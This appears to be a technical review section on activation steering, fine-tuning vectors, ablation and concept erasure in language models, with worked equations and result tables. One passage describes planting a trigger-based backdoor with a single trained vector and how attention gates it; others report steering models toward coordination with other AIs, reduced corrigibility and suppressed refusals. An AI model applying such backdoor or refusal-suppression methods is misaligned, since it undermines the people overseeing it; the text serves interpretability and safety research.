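The default kernel is Gaussian, k(h, b) = exp(−‖h − b‖²/2σ²), with gradient k(h, b)(b − h)/σ². The gradient moves the activation toward each target example and away from each source example, with weights that shrink with distance. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with targets at −2 and 2 and a source example at 0. The difference in means is zero, but with σ = 1 the gradient is 0.89 at h = 1 and −0.89 at h = −1, so each activation moves toward its nearer target. The method assumes that the score varies smoothly over activation space and that nearby activations need similar shifts.

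How much the direction varies depends on σ. If σ is very large, all examples have nearly equal weight and the Gaussian kernel also gives the difference in means. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples. If most distances are close to the median, as tends to happen in high-dimensional spaces, most weights are near 0.61 and the shift is again almost constant. Comparing the shifts on different inputs would show whether this happens in practice.

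The test of KAS used Gemma 2 9B, 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour, and a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Constant vector | KAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.7% | 39.5% | 40.2% |
| Corrigibility | 0.1% | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Hallucination | 24.0% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
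| Preference for immediate reward | 1.3% | 49.6% | 58.5% |
| Survival instinct | 43.7% | 43.6% | 43.8% |
| Sycophancy | 53.2% | 53.5% | 53.7% |

KAS was clearly better on three behaviours, and neither method had much effect on the last two. When used to suppress refusals, KAS outperformed a constant vector in two models and matched it in a third.

A version that uses less compute by approximating the kernel from 64 examples raised corrigibility further, to 51.8%, but was much worse at suppressing refusals in all three models. A more faithful kernel therefore does not always improve steering.

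### Predicting the layer

Where to Steer (W2S), a method by Gadgil and colleagues, predicts from the prompt which layer to steer. Each layer has its own constant vector, so changing the layer also changes the vector. To train the predictor, Gadgil and colleagues try every layer on each training question and record the one with the highest steerability.

With constant vectors, steering at the predicted layer raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama 2 (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen 1.5 (12%). Using the best layer for each question would raise it by 55% and 86%, respectively. Replacing the constant vector with L2S at a fixed layer increased steerability more than predicting the layer did, and combining L2S with W2S increased it most.

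W2S assumes that the best layer can be predicted from the prompt. On the open-ended tasks, its predictors picked the best layer only 40% to 45% of the time, though a wrong pick can still outperform the fixed layer if it is the second- or third-best layer.

The fact that the best layer varies between inputs is weak evidence about the concept's shape. Gadgil and colleagues build a small model in which different inputs need different layers. They note that one layer would always be best if the target behaviour were a linear function of the logits, the scores that the model turns into next-word probabilities. But their multiple-choice measure, a difference between two log-probabilities, is linear in the logits, so the variation they observed must come from nonlinear processing between layers or from noise in the scores.

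### The costs of flexibility

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the L2S network has about 823,000 parameters, 200 times as many as a constant vector. Parekh and colleagues trained it on roughly 1,200 safety requests. KAS stores its examples instead of fitting parameters, so 256 examples take up 256 times as much memory as one vector. SADI avoids this extra memory because it needs only a mask. For one task, 150 pairs of answers were enough to find the heads.

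More freedom in choosing a direction can also lower performance. Wang, Li and colleagues tested a version of IDEEA without the fixed pairing, so that each input could combine its nearest positive and negative clusters. With six clusters of each kind, this allows 36 directions instead of six. It scored lower than the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Also letting the numbers of positive and negative clusters differ lowered the score by another 0.041.

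Trying more settings also raises the chance that the best score is partly luck. The search covered 45 combinations of settings for IDEEA and nine for ITI. Wang, Li and colleagues guarded against this on TruthfulQA by choosing the settings on some questions and scoring them on others.

Another drawback is that researchers no longer have a single direction to inspect and name. They can compare a constant vector with directions for other concepts, ablate it, and know exactly what it will add for a future input. L2S can produce a vector that nobody has examined, and in one failure its response was harmless but unrelated to the image. IDEEA has a finite set of directions, but its min-perp version worked best on Gemma 2 9B with six at each of 48 heads, or 288 in all. With KAS, researchers can instead list the examples that contributed most to a shift.

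### A nonlinear concept or a more flexible map

An input-dependent method can score higher even when every concept involved is linear, so a higher score doesn't show that the concept is nonlinear. The task may combine several behaviours with a direction each, as in the safety test of L2S, or require opposite signs on different inputs, as in the test with images. A fixed map may do as well, as SEA did against min-perp on three of the six models. Later layers may also respond differently to the same displacement, even if the concept has one direction at the edited layer.

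Testing on new inputs rules out simple overfitting but none of these explanations. A better experiment would use one narrowly defined behaviour, balance the answer letters, and fit several rules to the same examples:

- a constant vector
- one direction with a size and sign that depend on the input
- an affine map
- a fully input-dependent rule

The comparison should search the same number of settings for each rule and evaluate the rules at equal damage to other behaviour. Without the rescaling to length η, KAS already provides three of the four rules. The dot-product kernel gives a constant vector, a squared dot product with an offset gives an affine map, and the Gaussian kernel gives the flexible rule. If the Gaussian kernel does no better than the affine map, the extra flexibility is unnecessary.

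The next step would be to steer each input with the vector computed for another input that needs the same behaviour and sign. If the scores do not drop, the differences between the vectors did not matter, and one vector for that behaviour would have been enough. In the L2S safety test, this would mean steering one harmful request with the vector predicted for another. The weekday circle can serve as a check on the method, since exchanging vectors between days should lower the scores there.

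A further control would be to fit KAS to source and target examples selected to have equal averages. Their difference in means would be zero, but in theory, with enough data, a Gaussian kernel gives a score of zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. If KAS still steered new inputs, it would be using structure that a difference in means cannot capture. Matching the covariances too would test whether that structure goes beyond what an affine map can use.

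Even if a flexible rule passed all these tests, its advantage might come from the later layers rather than from how the steered layer represents the concept. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the displacements at the steered layer between inputs that differ only in the concept, and checking whether those displacements lie along the same line.

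## Evidence from steering: does one vector act alike on every input?

Some of the best evidence for constant vectors comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning can learn a different change for every input, so it is informative when the learned change is nearly the same for all of them. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. The layer then outputs Wx + BAx, so the added vector BAx can vary with the input x.

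### Fine-tuning that adds one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured what LoRA adds in Gemma 3 12B. Their tasks tested whether a model can apply what it learned in training to a different kind of question. In one, the model learned to choose the riskier of two options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and then had to name the hidden city. A third task was similar but used hidden numerical functions instead of a city.

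They applied LoRA to a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so LoRA had learned to add vectors along one line, even on unrelated text. The vectors could still differ in size or sign.

A stricter test is to train a single vector from scratch, without LoRA. On these three tasks, the vector did at least as well as LoRA. It was the same for every input, but the experimenters chose where to add it. They added it only at the last token before the answer for the risk task, and only at the tokens of the code name for the cities and functions tasks. Finding the code name takes a simple check of the text, which the experimenters did separately, so the vector did not need to encode it.

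Retraining with a different random seed produced function vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, so more than one direction worked here too.

### How later layers supply the condition

In a fourth task, Wang and colleagues used one trained vector to give a model a backdoor, which seems to require a gate. The model had to choose the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They added the vector at the final token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and accuracy on new examples of the same kind was close to 100%.

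They suggest that attention supplies the condition. Adding a vector x to the final token's activation changes that token's query, which raises its attention score for any earlier token whose key matches the change. Suppose the trigger receives 2% of the attention and its score rises by 4, while other scores stay the same. Its share becomes

0.02e⁴ / (0.02e⁴ + 0.98) = 0.53

If the information that attention copies from the trigger makes risky choices more likely, the final token now receives much more of that information. In a prompt without the trigger, no token has the matching key, so x does not have this effect.

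To test this, they put the final token's original queries back into the steered model. Restoring them at every layer disabled the backdoor, so the behaviour depended on the changed queries. They regard this as preliminary evidence. The vector also worked only on familiar prompts. When asked whether it had a backdoor, the steered model scored below the original. LoRA failed this test too, so the failure is not specific to constant vectors.

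A vector added to the final logits has no later layers after it that could make its effect depend on the input. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trained such a vector on mathematics problems. The vector changed formatting and when the model stopped writing, but it could not adapt reasoning to the context. LoRA still performed better.

### Trained vectors against full fine-tuning

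Vectors at earlier layers do better on mathematics. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one constant vector per layer by rewarding correct answers. They compared the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder set. The training and test problems were of the same kind.

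| Model and test | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
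| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

In every row, the vectors achieved about 80% or more of the gain from full fine-tuning. LoRA usually came closer to the full gain, which suggests that some of the remaining gain requires a change that varies with the input.

Part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so a model that scored 1% before training may have solved more problems than that without boxing the answers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, fits this explanation. The last layer's vector mostly affected the first generated word, making "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier left attention largely unchanged and favoured words and symbols that structure a solution.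 A fixed vector with effects like these can help with almost any problem. Format probably explains less of the improvement in the Instruct model, which started from much higher scores.

A vector that is constant within a task may not carry over to a related one. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to take financial risks or write insecure code, then asked them to describe their own behaviour. After the code training, 85% of answers showed self-awareness with LoRA and 87% with a single trained vector. The share was only 18% to 22% when they applied risk vectors to the questions about code, and 10% or 11% when they applied code vectors to the questions about risk.

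The risk and code vectors were also nearly perpendicular. Low similarity alone is weak evidence of separate representations, because Wang and colleagues found it even between vectors trained for the same function. The failed transfer is stronger evidence because the transfer test measures the vectors' effects.

### When one direction is enough

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful constant vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They tested 20 concepts, such as apathy and a tendency to describe everything in terms of cooking, in three models. For each concept, they asked 100 questions under five pairs of contrasting prompts, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. When they searched only the 15 layers where these vectors agreed most, the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score hardly changed on average.

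Better search does not remove every difficulty. Robertson and colleagues define a concept's granularity as

granularity = (average similarity within a question) / (average similarity over all pairs)

If difference vectors for the same question have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, but the average over all pairs is 0.4, granularity is 2. Different prompts then give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46, so granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores.

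Constant vectors also work on average in open-ended text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they wrote summaries and could control topic, sentiment and readability. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Toxicity usually appeared only above strength 2, where the text was also breaking down. At high strengths, models invented facts that fitted the desired property and then began to repeat words.

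### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector can make the desired answer more likely on average while making it less likely on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They steered the chat models Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with difference-in-means vectors at seven strengths and measured each question's steerability. On several sets, steerability was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that adding the vector made the desired answer less likely.

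The label of the desired answer (A or B) explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets, but on others most of the variation remained unexplained. Vectors often worked better when the desired answer had one particular label, which was B for corrigibility and A for a dataset about self-awareness. The training questions labelled the desired answer A as often as B, but this balancing does not remove the bias, because the bias is in how far the vector shifts the answer rather than in which letter the model prefers before steering.

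Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors from ordinary prompts usually still worked, but less strongly on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their use, since steering is often meant to produce behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

Braun repeated the measurement on 36 of these sets in Llama 2, using seven kinds of training prompt. Depending on the prompt type, steering shifted the model's answers in the opposite of the intended direction on 29% to 43% of questions. The share on individual sets ranged from 3% to 50%.

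The same sets were easy or hard to steer whichever prompt type produced the vector. Individual questions were less consistent, and for some pairs of prompt types the two vectors' effects were negatively correlated across questions. Reversal therefore depends on the vector as well as the question, so another constant vector might help some of the questions that moved the wrong way.

### What predicts reliability

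Braun found that vectors were more reliable when the individual activation differences agreed with their average. Let Δᵢ be the difference for one pair of examples and v the average of all the differences. If every Δᵢ has length L, then

average cosine similarity = E[Δᵢ·v] / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖² / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖/L

On the most steerable sets, the typical difference was about twice as long as v, which implies an average cosine similarity with v of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. On the least steerable sets, it was more than four times as long, which implies an average similarity below 0.25, or an angle of more than 75 degrees. The differences within each set varied little in length, so variation in direction was the more likely cause of failure.

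Agreement can be low even when the same displacement is correct for every input. Suppose the concept lies along the first coordinate and the answer letter along the second. Two pairs might have the differences (1, 1.7) and (1, −1.7), whose cosine similarity is −0.49. Their average, (1, 0), is still the correct displacement for both, because the letter should not change. Low agreement is a problem only if the disagreement concerns the behaviour itself. Robertson and colleagues' measure helps check this by separating disagreement between prompts from disagreement between questions, although questions can also differ in irrelevant ways.

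Reliability also rose with the discriminability index. This index is the distance between the average positive and negative activations along v, divided by their typical spread. If the two groups overlap heavily, shifting one group so that its average matches the other's still leaves many activations on the wrong side.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) models the variation between inputs by giving each input its own axis. In this model, steerability is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between that axis and the steering vector. If m = n = 1, steerability is greatest at 45° and zero at 0° and 90°, so a fixed vector would work well on some inputs and fail on others. The multiplicative form is an assumption and needs support from measured effects.

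### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive the variation from the model's later layers. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. This equals r·p, where p is the list of next-token probabilities and r is a list with a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token.

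A small vector v added to an activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian from that activation to the logits. The rule that turns logits into probabilities gives

Δp ≈ (diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv

where diag(p) is a matrix with p on its diagonal. Multiplying by r gives the change in the concept's probability:

r·Δp ≈ Σ pᵧrᵧ(Jv)ᵧ − (Σ pᵧrᵧ)(Σ pᵧ(Jv)ᵧ)

The sums run over every token y in the vocabulary. The right-hand side is the covariance of r and Jv, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

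r·Δp ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how much the vector changes the relative scores of plausible next words. Responsiveness is how readily the concept's probability can change in a given context. Alignment is whether the changes favour the concept's words over others.

Suppose the next word is "green" with probability 0.2 or "blue" with probability 0.8, and the concept is green. A vector that raises the logit of "green" by 1 has a capacity of 0.4, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so the predicted rise in the probability of "green" is 0.16. If the vector raises both logits by 1, capacity is zero and the probabilities don't change. If it raises "green" by 1 but "blue" by 2, alignment is −1 and the probability of "green" is predicted to fall by 0.16, even though its logit rises.

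Because r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.03 when q is 0.001. It also falls as q approaches 1, because q can rise little further.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Capacity was concentrated in a few directions that varied with context. The median effective number of directions ranged from 23 to 47 across the models, out of thousands of coordinates.

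As long as the steered text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Random vectors showed the same pattern, so the limit on what any vector could do came mainly from the context.

To see how the factors combine, they added difference-in-means vectors at one of the last eight tokens in each of 16,000 web passages. They then measured the change in the concept's probability at the end of the passage and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment reversed the effect, so the vector made its own concept less likely. These comparisons leave out the middle half of cases for each factor, so they overstate the difference between two typical inputs.

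A vector's effect can vary even within one prompt. Shafran and Geva added a vector for green at each token of "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and calculated its effect on the probability that the next word is "green". The final token had the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. The predicted effect at "green" was 3.2 times as large as at the final token.

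### What the transfer test adds

Shafran and Geva also calculated the best direction for a concept separately in each context. These directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in later ones, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

It is tempting to conclude that no constant vector could work, but this does not follow. Suppose each context's best direction is

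vᵢ = √0.2 s + √0.8 uᵢ

where s is a shared direction and the uᵢ are perpendicular to s and to one another, all of length 1. Any two best directions have a similarity of 0.2, but each has a similarity of √0.2, or 0.45, to s. Averaging many of them cancels the uᵢ and leaves s. A constant vector along s would move every activation partly in its own best direction. It would need about 2.2 times the strength to move as far that way, which could cause more damage.

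Cosine similarity can also exaggerate the differences. Shafran and Geva's "best" direction is the one that raises the concept most for a given overall change in the output. Components with little effect on later layers barely change the output, so two best directions can differ greatly in those components and still have similar effects.

The transfer test addresses this second objection by applying the best direction from one context in another and measuring its alignment through the second context's later layers. The score is that alignment divided by the alignment of the second context's own best direction. If the directions differed only in components that later layers ignore, scores would be close to 1. The average score was below 0.1 in early layers and at most 0.4 in later ones, so the differences affect the output.

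However, a direction from a single context partly reflects the peculiarities of that context, which averaging across contexts might cancel. If effects combine as the vectors do in the example above, a transfer score of 0.4 between individual directions is compatible with a score of √0.4, or about 0.63, for their shared part. A direct test would be to average the best directions from many contexts and apply the result to a new one.

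The experiment on web passages comes closest to such a test, because a difference in means is an average. Its vectors promoted the concept when all three factors were high and suppressed it when alignment was low. An average direction can therefore exist and still have the opposite of its intended effect in some contexts.

The search for the best directions was also limited to eight texts per concept. These texts were neutral because even random directions align with a concept in texts that already express it. But experimenters usually want to steer particular inputs, such as harmful requests, and the best directions for those might be more similar to each other than the best directions for unrelated neutral texts.

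The best directions could also differ between contexts because the next word differs, even if the model represents the concept in the same way. A concept's token set contained every token that appeared in its examples and never in the neutral ones, and different members of the set may be plausible in different contexts. For geographic locations, a city's name might fit in one context and a compass direction in another.

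A first-order calculation also describes only small steps, but steering in practice often uses large ones. Shafran and Geva found that a related approximation predicted the overall change in the output well across a wide range of strengths, but this does not show that the change favours the concept. Steering also usually continues throughout a response, so the first steered words become part of the context and may make the concept more responsive to further steering.

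One experiment covered longer responses, of up to 50 tokens. At each generation step, Shafran and Geva added the vector at a quarter of the positions. Their steering score combined how well the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was. Choosing the positions with the highest predicted effect improved this score by 44% on average over choosing them at random, and did better in 19 of 20 settings. The three factors are therefore useful beyond a single token, and the same vector acts differently depending on where it is added.

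### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A probe's direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly if it relies on differences that later layers don't use. In Shafran and Geva's tests, difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than linear probe directions.

Steering also works better for some concepts than for others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well a concept could be decoded by applying a model's output layer directly to an earlier activation. Across 24 concept families, this score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect on them.

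Good separation can also be an artefact of the measurement. Braun found that two kinds of linear classifier separated positive from negative activations even on the sets where steering worked worst. But Braun tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to train them, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates, so overfitting alone could explain the separation.

Shafran and Geva address this with the causal probe. They average the measure of capacity over a concept's training texts, find the 128 directions with the most capacity, and train a linear probe that can use only those. The causal probe raised the median steering score by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%.

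A causal probe still gives one constant vector per concept and layer, so its advantage over an ordinary probe comes from a better direction rather than from adapting to the input. It often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which is much simpler to compute. An input-dependent method that beats an ordinary probe's direction may therefore do so because that direction is a weak baseline, and the difference in means is a fairer one.

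## Evidence from ablation and concept erasure

Ablation tests whether an unsteered model relies on a direction. If removing the direction lowers performance more than removing random directions does, the model was using information along that direction on the inputs tested.

An ablated direction may not represent the same thing in every context. Suppose it tracks sentiment in film reviews and formality in emails. Ablating it would lower accuracy on a sentiment test made of film reviews, just as it would if the direction tracked sentiment in all text. Only repeating the ablation in other contexts would distinguish the two cases.

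A drop after ablating one direction also doesn't show whether other directions carry the concept. For example, researchers first reported that a single direction mediates refusal, but later work found more than one.

An ablation that does not lower performance is harder to interpret. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports an example from Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 answers intact, because later passes restored the content. Removing ten directions at the same point left only 6 intact. The ten directions also carried other content, so the second result does not measure how many backups the concept had. But it does show that the model depended on its activations at that point, even though the first ablation left every answer intact.

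### Zero, the mean or another input

Removing a component means replacing its value with another. Directional ablation uses zero. Marshall and colleagues rejected zero as the reference point, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls it arbitrary.

Suppose the component along v̂ is 12 on positive reviews and 10 on negative ones. Zero is 10 units from the nearest ordinary value, five times the difference that carries the sentiment. Replacing the component with its overall mean, 11, removes the same information, since every review again ends up with the same value. The two edits differ only by a constant:

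[h − (h·v̂)v̂ + 11v̂] − [h − (h·v̂)v̂] = 11v̂

Because the mean activation along v̂ is 11, zero ablation is the same as mean ablation plus a constant steering vector, −11v̂, and either part could cause the damage. If the mean were zero, the two edits would be identical.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Let a be the component on a prompt and a′ its value on a matched prompt of the opposite class. Replacing a with r gives a dose of

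λ = (2r − a − a′)/(a − a′)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 substitutes the opposite class's value.

| Replacement | Dose on a positive review | Dose on a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −11 | 11 |
| Overall mean, 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another positive review, 12 | 1 | −1 |
| Value from another negative review, 10 | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes both positive and negative reviews look extremely negative. Accuracy could therefore fall sharply on positive reviews and improve on negative ones, even though the edit removes the same information from both.

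Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. This keeps the component within its ordinary range, but the size of the change depends on which input supplies the value. If experimenters choose that input at random, they have to average the effects over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that this differs from mean ablation, which measures the effect of substituting a single average value.

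Experimenters often choose a matched counterpart for each prompt instead, which someone has to write. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this a partial ablation, since the replacement depends on the prompt and may still carry information about it. The intervention is also input-conditional, and in the example it lowers positive reviews by 2 and raises negative ones by 2. Success with such swaps therefore does not show that a constant vector would work.

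According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt in the dataset is harmful, replacing a component's output with its mean leaves the average level of harmfulness in place.

Li and Janson argue that replacing a component's activation can do damage by deleting information the model needs or by "spoofing" later layers, which means inserting misleading information. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that harms performance least. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences where it had to name the person who receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the apparent importance of these components under the usual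 methods.

The choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as important and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. When the experiment instead removed the important components and kept the rest, the choice changed the result by only seven points. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations and found almost no difference between using zero and using the overall mean, because the mean was close to zero.

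### When other components compensate

Ablation can understate a component's importance because other components make up for its loss, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair is opposition that was there all along. They studied four chat models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the dose on those neurons and measured the contribution of 81 directions in later layers, which they modelled as

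contribution = b + γλ

Suppose b is 1 and γ is −3. The direction normally contributes −2, which opposes the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, so ablation adds 3 units of support, which hide part of the loss. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 slopes were negative.

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at other doses between −1 and 1 fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The average response was therefore roughly proportional to the displacement, which modestly supports constant vectors. But this evidence comes from one narrow task, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, the range where strong steering operates.

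Which components take over also depends on which ones were removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared removing a known circuit with removing other components whose loss did similar damage. The other removals did not expose the same backup components.

### Iterative projection and amnesic probing

Concept erasure aims to make a concept unreadable from the whole activation, which is a stricter goal than removing one direction. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats until new classifiers fail.

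The earlier example with true and false statements shows how this can remove too much. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), moves the true statements to (2, 2) and (4, 4) and the false ones to (1, 1) and (3, 3). The true statements still have a higher average, so a second round removes the direction (1, 1). Every statement is then at (0, 0), which erases the topic as well as the truth value.

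Elazar and colleagues used INLP in 2021 for amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. The test has four steps:

1. Confirm that a probe can read the property.
2. Remove the property and measure the model's performance.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and compare.
4. Add the correct labels back and check whether performance recovers.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on BERT, an early language model, using INLP and newer methods, including LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

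| Property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

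BERT's activations have only 768 coordinates, so hundreds of projections leave little of each activation intact. For two of the three properties, random removal did more harm than INLP, so the performance drop after INLP cannot be evidence that BERT used those properties. With LEACE, targeted removal did more harm than random removal for all three properties.

### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves the result about equal means mentioned earlier and its converse. Together, they establish that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation.

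In one half of the proof, all classes have the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at that average, so its average score is the same for every class. Scores may still vary within a class, but if the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, then by Jensen's inequality this variation cannot reduce the expected loss. The classifier therefore does no better than if it gave every input the same score.

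Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the affine map that does so with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two values, and a covariance Σ that has an inverse, the general formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·d)]d, where w = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference in means and μ is the overall mean. In the example, d is (2, 0), μ is (3, 2), and w is (2, −2), a multiple of the probe's weights. So LEACE measures the concept with the probe's weights and moves the activation along the difference in means.

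| Statement | Original | After directional ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, first topic | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| True, second topic | (5, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |
| False, first topic | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| False, second topic | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |

LEACE and directional ablation both make true and false statements indistinguishable. LEACE moves each statement's activation by one unit and keeps the difference between topics at (2, 2). Directional ablation moves the activations by 1 to 5 units and reduces that difference to (0, 2). *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the two edits are the same if the activations have zero mean and their covariance is the identity matrix.

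LEACE uses a fixed map to prevent every linear classifier from detecting a concept, so erasing the concept this way does not require inferring what kind of input is present. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the map.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer to remove part-of-speech information. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that guessing from token frequencies alone would give. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than one that ignores context, so some of the rise in Pythia probably came from damage to other information.

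### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Classes with equal averages can still have different distributions, as in the earlier example with targets at −2 and 2 and a source at 0. A classifier that squares the coordinate separates the two classes perfectly.

Later methods try to remove these nonlinear traces. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that gives the classes matching distributions, not just matching averages. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that several earlier nonlinear erasers still left the concept partly recoverable. Their own method gradually reduces every statistical dependence it can detect, but also loses some other information.

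Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lost less of the other information when erasing gender from BERT representations of short biographies. Their eraser cut a classifier's accuracy at recognising gender to about 56%, which they describe as approximately chance. Accuracy at recognising professions stayed at about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Akbari and colleagues' method at the same level of erasure. Simai and colleagues' proof of complete erasure assumes conditions that training only approximates.

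A nonlinear probe may still detect a concept after LEACE, but as with any probe, this does not show that the model uses the concept. However, the model's later layers are also nonlinear, so LEACE does not guarantee that they cannot recover it.

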